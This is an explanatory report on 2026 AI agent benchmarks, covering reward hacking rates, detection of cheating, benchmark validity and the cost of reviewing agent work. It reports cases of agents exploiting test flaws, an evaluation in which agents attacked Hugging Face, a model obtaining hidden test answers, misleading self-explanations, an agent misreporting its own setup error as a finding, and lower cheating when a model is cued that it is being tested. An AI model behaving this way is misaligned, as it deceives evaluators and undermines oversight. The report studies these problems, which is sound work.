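An agent may exploit a weakness in the test if it can't do a task or finds an easier way to pass it. Researchers call this reward hacking. For its own tasks, METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows.

Such weaknesses are common. Tech and Finance Blog's *AI Agent Benchmarks in 2026* reports that a Berkeley team found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, and that a program built to exploit them scored 100% on five of the ten without solving any tasks. The team didn't accuse the leading models of using these flaws. But models do find flaws without help. According to Stewart, GPT-6 Astra found a way to break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark.

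In an extreme case, some agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR concluded in August 2026 that the agents in the evaluation seemed to be acting mainly to find out how it was scored.

Measured rates of cheating vary widely. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the AI safety company Gray Swan, which runs each model repeatedly through 25 scenarios. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), posted on LessWrong, gives early results from a benchmark still in development. The table also includes METR's result for the software benchmark MirrorCode, as cited by Rogero.

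| Source | Model | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, February–March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 80% | Runs with an attempt to cheat on an early version of MirrorCode |
| peralice, November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 30% | Average cheating rate in test environments |
| peralice, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 10% | Average cheating rate in the same environments |
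| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Runs with a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | The same |

The rates are comparable only within one test. MirrorCode's figure includes failed attempts. Gray Swan's scenarios also cover harmful shortcuts that have little to do with a benchmark score, such as freeing disk space by deleting a file another team is using. The seven models with the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In June, however, METR had found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. OpenAI's newer models may have improved, or the difference could come from the tasks.

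It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more, as three studies in Rogero's survey disagree. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's models. ImpossibleBench found the same, except for Claude models, and SpecBench found that more capable models cheat less. Task difficulty seems to have a more consistent effect. Models that behave well on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions, so a benchmark's hardest tier, where honest passes are rarest, may need the closest checking.

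### Telling earned passes from unearned ones

Evaluators usually look for cheating in the log of each run, often using an AI model to flag suspicious cases for human review. The agent's written reasoning can help, since 72% of reward-hacking episodes in one study that Rogero cites included an explicit justification. But a reviewer who relied on these justifications would miss the other 28%, and models can learn to hide their reasoning if developers penalise it in training.

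An agent's account of its work can also mislead a reviewer. When peralice looked at the few runs in which Fable 5.2 had apparently cheated, the model's explanations seemed so honest that the grader appeared to be wrong. On closer inspection, the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference mattered. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare the explanation with the files.

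Another approach is to include tasks that no agent can pass honestly, so that any pass is evidence of a shortcut. Impossible tasks are a fault in an ordinary benchmark, but they work well for detecting shortcuts if the developers know which ones they are and leave them out of the score.

Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably stop it. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. These percentages could come from as few as 20 runs per instruction, so the increase may be chance, but there is no sign that either added instruction greatly reduced cheating.

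Newer models may respond more to cues that they are being tested. In one environment designed to tempt agents to cheat, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, it makes benchmark scores more trustworthy, because agents cheat less when told they are in a test, but it also makes the measured cheating rate a poor guide to their behaviour when nothing suggests a test.

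Evaluators who find unearned passes have to decide how to score them. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks legitimately, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30. Its score is 70% if the evaluators accept every pass and 50% if they count cheating as failure. If they drop the 20 tasks, its score is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer, who didn't get the work. But it can understate ability, because the agent might have completed some of those tasks if the shortcut hadn't been available. Dropping those tasks from the score probably overstates ability, since agents tend to cheat on the ones they find hardest.

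METR faced this choice with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had obtained information about hidden tests on one task and the expected answer on another. METR reported that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such cases, and it didn't regard the result as a robust measure of the model's ability. METR's post made the problem public, although OpenAI had the right to review and approve it.

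The most informative correction is to close the loophole and rerun the agent on the affected tasks, so that it has to do the work. This costs more than rescoring old files and may take several rounds. Terminal-Bench had reached version 4.0 when peralice tested Fable 5.2 on one of its tasks with known flaws, and the model exploited those flaws.

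## Whether scores predict performance at real work

A benchmark score covers only the work that developers could turn into tasks and grade, and a job includes much more, so the score is limited even when the tasks are sound and it was obtained honestly. To find out how much this matters, some organisations have tested agents on their own employees' work, and others have measured how quickly people work with AI tools.

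### What the tests leave out

Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents all give the agent one fixed prompt and grade one set of outputs. People at work usually go back and forth to settle what the client wants. For example, a client who has seen the first earbud clip may decide that the product should turn more slowly, or that the fifth clip should show something else. Leaving out this exchange can raise scores, because the agent never has to handle a changed request, or lower them, because the agent can't fix a draft that a client would have returned with a one-line correction.

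The tasks also lack the context of a company's policies, processes and strategy. In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote from a price list. A real account manager might also know that this customer has negotiated a discount, or that the factory can't deliver before March. Developers also remove confidential and personal data, which Brand and Burnham think may simplify the files. They consider the missing context less of a problem in the Remote Labor Index, since a freelancer normally knows little about the client's business either.

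Some work is missing from benchmarks because the official task lists don't contain it. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes TaskNet, a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers to build detailed task lists for six occupations. The researchers found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET, the database behind both GDPval and Agents' Last Exam. That is about 13 per occupation, compared with an average of 33 O*NET tasks for each of the 44 occupations in GDPval. The two sets of occupations differ, and TaskNet may divide work more finely, but the official lists could well omit a substantial part of some jobs.

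Nobody holds an agent responsible for a benchmark answer. An accountant who signs a tax return can lose clients or a licence over a mistake, and so has good reason to double-check odd figures. When an employer delegates the return to an agent, a person must still take responsibility for it and understand the work well enough to approve it.

Benchmarks also specify what the agent should work on. InnovationEval, from Epoch AI, leaves more of that choice to the agent. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a machine-learning technique that would match the improvement in a recent paper the models had never seen. The technique in the recent paper has an AI system teach itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the improvement, even though they ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The comparison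 involves only one paper, and it is demanding because the human idea had already succeeded, while many ideas that researchers try do not. Still, these agents were much weaker at finding a good idea than their scores on well-defined programming tasks would suggest.

Some newer tests restore part of the missing context. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports results for 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays, where duties change and the agent must follow the organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed fewer than 20%. These top two models were only a point apart on Agents' Last Exam in late November. Agents with similar scores on separate tasks may therefore differ widely over a whole day, although the harness could also explain some of the gap.

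### Delegating tasks or automating jobs

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham expected that if agents approached the maximum score on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, the professions concerned would delegate more work to AI rather than disappear. Programmers had already gone through a similar change, writing less code themselves and spending more time planning, delegating and checking the results. Brand and Burnham therefore expect agents to become more useful as their scores on these benchmarks rise, but mainly for isolated tasks.

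Sun and colleagues make a stronger claim for Agents' Last Exam. They argue that passing its exams for a profession shows an agent is ready for sustained, economically valuable work in that profession. If agents eventually saturate such benchmarks, the paper argues, they can perform the underlying workflows well enough for industry to adopt them. Sun and colleagues are more cautious about the wider economy, where they say only that progress on the benchmark "may begin to register".

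Whether scores predict performance at real work depends mostly on how much of a profession resembles the benchmark's tasks. Sun's team have a better basis for their claim than the developers of an exam would, because their tasks are whole procedures in professional software. But they include only tasks whose results can be checked, and they specify what the agent should deliver. A perfect score would therefore show that an agent can do the part of the profession that can be specified in advance and checked afterwards. Industry might adopt the agent for that part alone.

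In the survey behind APEX-Agents, analysts, consultants and lawyers spent 47% of their time on core professional activities. If agents did all of that work perfectly and instantly, and everything else took as long as before, each professional would need 53% of the original time and could produce roughly 1.9 times as much (1/0.53). If checking the agents' work took a quarter of the time that the core work used to take, the figure would fall to about 1.5.

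That would be a very large increase in productivity, but it wouldn't automate the whole job. It could still eliminate jobs, because a firm with a fixed amount of work would need about a third fewer professionals. Brand and Burnham's distinction between tasks and jobs is sound, but it doesn't imply that professionals will keep their jobs.

### Epoch AI's trial with its own work

A more direct way to see whether agents can do a job is to give them its tasks and judge the results as an employer would. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed doing this regularly with tasks people really perform, because benchmarks kept running into the same limitations. Anson Ho, the researcher who wrote it, tried to automate his own work. The AI failed every task, though Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

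*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a larger version in October. According to Mantell and Stewart, it had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt per task and no human help.

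Epoch judged the outputs by the criteria it applies to its employees' work. A score of 100% meant that automating the task would be fine. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. The remaining 35% may also contain the hardest part of the work. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

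In a pilot experiment, Astra set too low a limit on the length of the tested models' output, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the finished report could easily have believed it, so an expert would need to check the work closely. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's visual style but still produced a chart too cluttered to communicate its point, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

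Models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement, but models with downloadable weights struggled even with the well-defined work. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable version on its first attempt. Epoch has since partly automated that step. Removing the task makes the published result look worse for AI, because with it included, one task in twelve would have been suitable for at least partial automation, instead of none.

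Tests of newer models led to the same conclusion. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on real Epoch tasks for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees. The six included the two leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. On 11 November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, five points above the October leaders (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Even the highest score on the index was therefore not enough to show that an agent could do Epoch's work unaided.

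These are small trials, and Epoch both set the standard and applied it. One lucky attempt can noticeably shift an average over 11 tasks. Even a model that failed all 11 could have an acceptance rate of up to about 26% on similar tasks, by the Wilson interval. Another employer might care less about house style or employ people for more routine work. The standard is also strict, because editors revise human drafts too. Scoring Epoch employees' first drafts by the same criteria would show how far the agents were from ordinary human work.

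### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which draws on far more everyday use, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that these were tasks researchers had delegated to agents, not a random sample of research work.

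The difference matters for the trend because a change in the mix of tasks can raise the completion rate even if the agents don't improve. Suppose agents complete 70% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones throughout the year. If the routine share of delegated tasks grows from 6% in March to 52% in October, the completion rate rises from 23% to 46%. Researchers could produce such a shift by learning which tasks to delegate. They could equally have handed over harder work as their confidence grew, in which case the published rise understates the improvement in agents. Benchmark scores also rose sharply over those months, so better agents probably account for at least part of the published rise.

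The average hides large differences between kinds of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A manager would delegate these tasks very differently, and the 46% average is a poor guide to both.

METR's time horizons allow a rough comparison between a benchmark and real work. The curve for GPT-5, from August 2025, predicts a success rate of about 44% on tasks that take people three hours. More than a year later, OpenAI's agents did only about as well on OpenAI's own research tasks of similar length, although the best models by then had much longer horizons. A model with a 16-hour horizon and a curve of the same shape as GPT-5's would complete about 80% of three-hour tasks.

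Part of this gap comes from how long the work takes humans, because OpenAI's researchers already know the code and so finish faster than METR's professionals would. If an outsider would need nine hours for work that takes an OpenAI researcher three, the predicted success rate for the 16-hour model drops to about 61%. The rest of the gap may come from vaguer instructions, a greater need for judgement, or stricter standards of completion. The comparison is too rough to measure the gap precisely, but it suggests that success rates on METR's well-defined tasks overstate success on research work of the same length.

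### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to use

Programming allows a closer comparison because researchers can judge the same code in two ways. A benchmark runs automated tests on it, while the maintainers of a real project also read it before they merge it into the project's official version.

In a study from March 2026, METR asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 changes that agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Roughly half the changes that passed the automated tests would not have been good enough to merge. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written a change. To correct for their inconsistency, METR included human changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only about two-thirds of those, so the agents' code would have looked even worse without the correction.

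If an agent passes 80% of the tests and half of its passing changes are good enough to merge, only 40% of its work is ready to use. The agents METR tested had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally receive comments and submit a better version, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents could do. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the share of passing changes that are good enough to merge could be different for current ones.

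An earlier METR study, from August 2025, estimated how much work such code still needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks and passed the tests on about 38% of them. None of the changes that METR reviewed was ready to merge. Common problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and poor code quality. METR estimated that finishing a change that passed the tests would take a programmer another 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

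The agent's success rate was 38% when judged by tests, but zero when judged by whether the code was finished to the maintainers' standard. A change that passed the tests could still save about two-thirds of the working time, not counting the time needed to understand it. The test score would therefore greatly overstate the agent's usefulness to an employer who wanted to leave it unsupervised, while the maintainers' standard might greatly understate it if a programmer were going to finish the job.

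### Do people work faster with AI?

Researchers can measure how useful AI is to people at work by randomly deciding who may use it for which task. In July 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues at METR published a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

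The experts in the trial didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. Beforehand, they expected it to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Users' impressions are therefore a poor substitute for measurement, and a less reliable check on a ranking. The models in the trial could already solve around half or more of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so a model can evidently score respectably on a benchmark and still slow an expert down.

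The setting was unusually difficult for AI to help with, because these developers already knew their large, mature projects in detail and the projects had high standards that weren't always written down. The result is weak evidence about programmers who are new to the code, and the models used are now long out of date.

In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up it had begun with newer tools. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both margins of error included zero. METR also considered the data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI would have helped most on those tasks, the trial underestimated the benefit of AI.

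METR's note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) used a design that avoids this problem. METR gave all participants the same task and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives a model additional training. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

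The comparison doesn't show how long the work would have taken without AI, but it helps to interpret the difference between two models' scores. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5's automation rate was almost four times that of Opus 4.6, 15.8% to 4.2%. The ratio of the scores was about twice the ratio of the working speeds. The two tests involve very different work, so this can't be used to convert scores into speeds, but it is a reason not to read a fourfold score as fourfold usefulness. The script also has an unusually clear goal, and METR describes the exercise as a pilot.

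### Work done alone and work done with a person

Most of the evidence that benchmarks overstate usefulness comes from agents working alone. Maintainers would reject about half the code that passed the tests, Epoch would not accept its agents' work without revision, and OpenAI's agents did worse on research tasks than time horizons would suggest. The developers took 19% longer when they used AI, which shows that good scores can also mislead about how much AI helps people, at least for experts using the tools of early 2025.

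Some evidence also suggests that benchmarks understate usefulness, mainly when a person is available to help. A deliverable that narrowly fails can still save hours, and a user can correct a misunderstanding in one message. Poor elicitation and faulty tasks can lower scores further. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily even though the agents fail more than half of their longer tasks. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, according to OpenAI, and the heaviest users up to $23,000, according to Udinmwen. Heavy use is weaker evidence than a trial, because the researchers don't pay those prices themselves and might overestimate the benefit, as the developers in METR's study did.

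The evidence that benchmark scores overstate how well agents work unsupervised is stronger than the evidence that they understate performance. Several tests with different methods found overstatement, including one in which reviewers judged code that had already passed the benchmark. The evidence for understatement relies more on selected users and on estimates of time saved. Employers often need to know whether an agent can work without supervision at all.

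### Why an average can't settle whether to check the work

An agent's average score doesn't show whether its failures are predictable. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 of a company's 100 tasks. If it fails only on tasks that involve foreign tax, the company can give those to a person and the rest to the agent. If the failures follow no visible pattern, someone has to check all 100 deliverables to find the ten bad ones.

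OpenAI's figures show some useful variation, since its agents do far better at checking training runs than at writing complex inference code. But the 79% for checking training runs is an average. A researcher who delegates one of these checks doesn't know whether it will be among the fifth or so that fail, and would need to know what tends to go wrong before relying on the result.

High reliability is also hard to prove with a small benchmark. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row. An agent would therefore have to pass about 300 tasks without a failure to provide reasonable evidence that its failure rate was below 1%. Agents' Last Exam version 1.1 has only 122 tasks, so a failure rate of about 2.4% would remain plausible even after a perfect run, and those tasks are spread across dozens of fields.

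A company doesn't always need that much reliability. Epoch partly automated the making of its basic charts when the agent produced an acceptable one most of the time. A person can usually judge a chart quickly and ask for another, so a failure does little harm. Errors can be harder to catch in a contract, where a faulty clause may go unnoticed for years.

### What it costs to check, redo or miss a mistake

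The earlier estimate of time saved on GDPval assumed that a reviewer catches every bad deliverable. A more realistic calculation includes mistakes that get through and allows for human error too. Let *H* be the cost of doing a task by hand, *e* the chance that a person makes a serious mistake, and *L* the loss if a mistake reaches the client. The agent costs *A* and succeeds with probability *p*. A review costs *R* and catches a share *d* of the agent's failures, after which a person redoes the task. The expected costs are:

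- by hand: *H* + *eL*
- agent without review: *A* + (1 − *p*)*L*
- agent with review: *A* + *R* + (1 − *p*)*dH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d* + *de*)*L*

In a made-up example, a person can do a task for $400, with a 2% chance of a serious mistake. An agent costs $10 and succeeds 75% of the time, and a $100 review catches 90% of its failures.

| Loss from a missed mistake | By hand | Agent with review | Agent without review |
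|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $404 | $206 | $60 |
| $5,000 | $500 | $348 | $1,260 |
| $50,000 | $1,400 | $1,675 | $12,510 |

Running the agent and reviewing its work costs $110 per task. Redoing the failures that the reviewer catches adds an average of $90 (0.25 × 0.9 × $400). About 2.95% of tasks still reach the client with a serious mistake. At a loss of $5,000 per mistake, for example, this adds an average of $147.50.

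The cheapest method depends on how much a mistake would cost. If it would cost less than about $860, the company should use the agent's work without review. Between that and about $21,000, it should have a person check the work. Above $21,000, it should have a person do the work, because the agent's work, even after review, contains slightly more mistakes than a person's. The same benchmark score can therefore justify full automation, supervised use or no use at all.

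If the agent's success rate rose to 95% and everything else stayed the same, using its work unchecked would be cheapest if a mistake cost the company less than about $2,700, roughly three times the old limit. Above that, reviewing the agent's work would always be cheaper than using it unchecked or doing the task by hand, because fewer than 1% of deliverables would still contain a mistake after review. This assumes that the remaining failures are as easy to detect as before, but they may be harder. A reviewer can spot a corrupted file immediately, but might overlook a missing tax deadline or an experiment whose main finding was caused by a fault in its set-up.

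The assumption that the reviewer catches every failure can matter more than the score. Imagine two agents that would tie on a leaderboard because both succeed 75% of the time on the task where a missed failure costs $5,000. One fails in obvious ways, so the reviewer catches every failure and the expected cost is $235. The other makes plausible mistakes, and the reviewer catches only half of them. Its expected cost is about $798, more than the $500 it costs to do the work by hand.

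Benchmark developers could measure this difference with deliverables they already have. They could mix failed deliverables with successful ones, give professionals a realistic amount of time to review them, and record how many failures the professionals catch and how much good work they reject. A company deciding how closely to supervise an agent could find those figures more useful than a few extra points on the agent's score.
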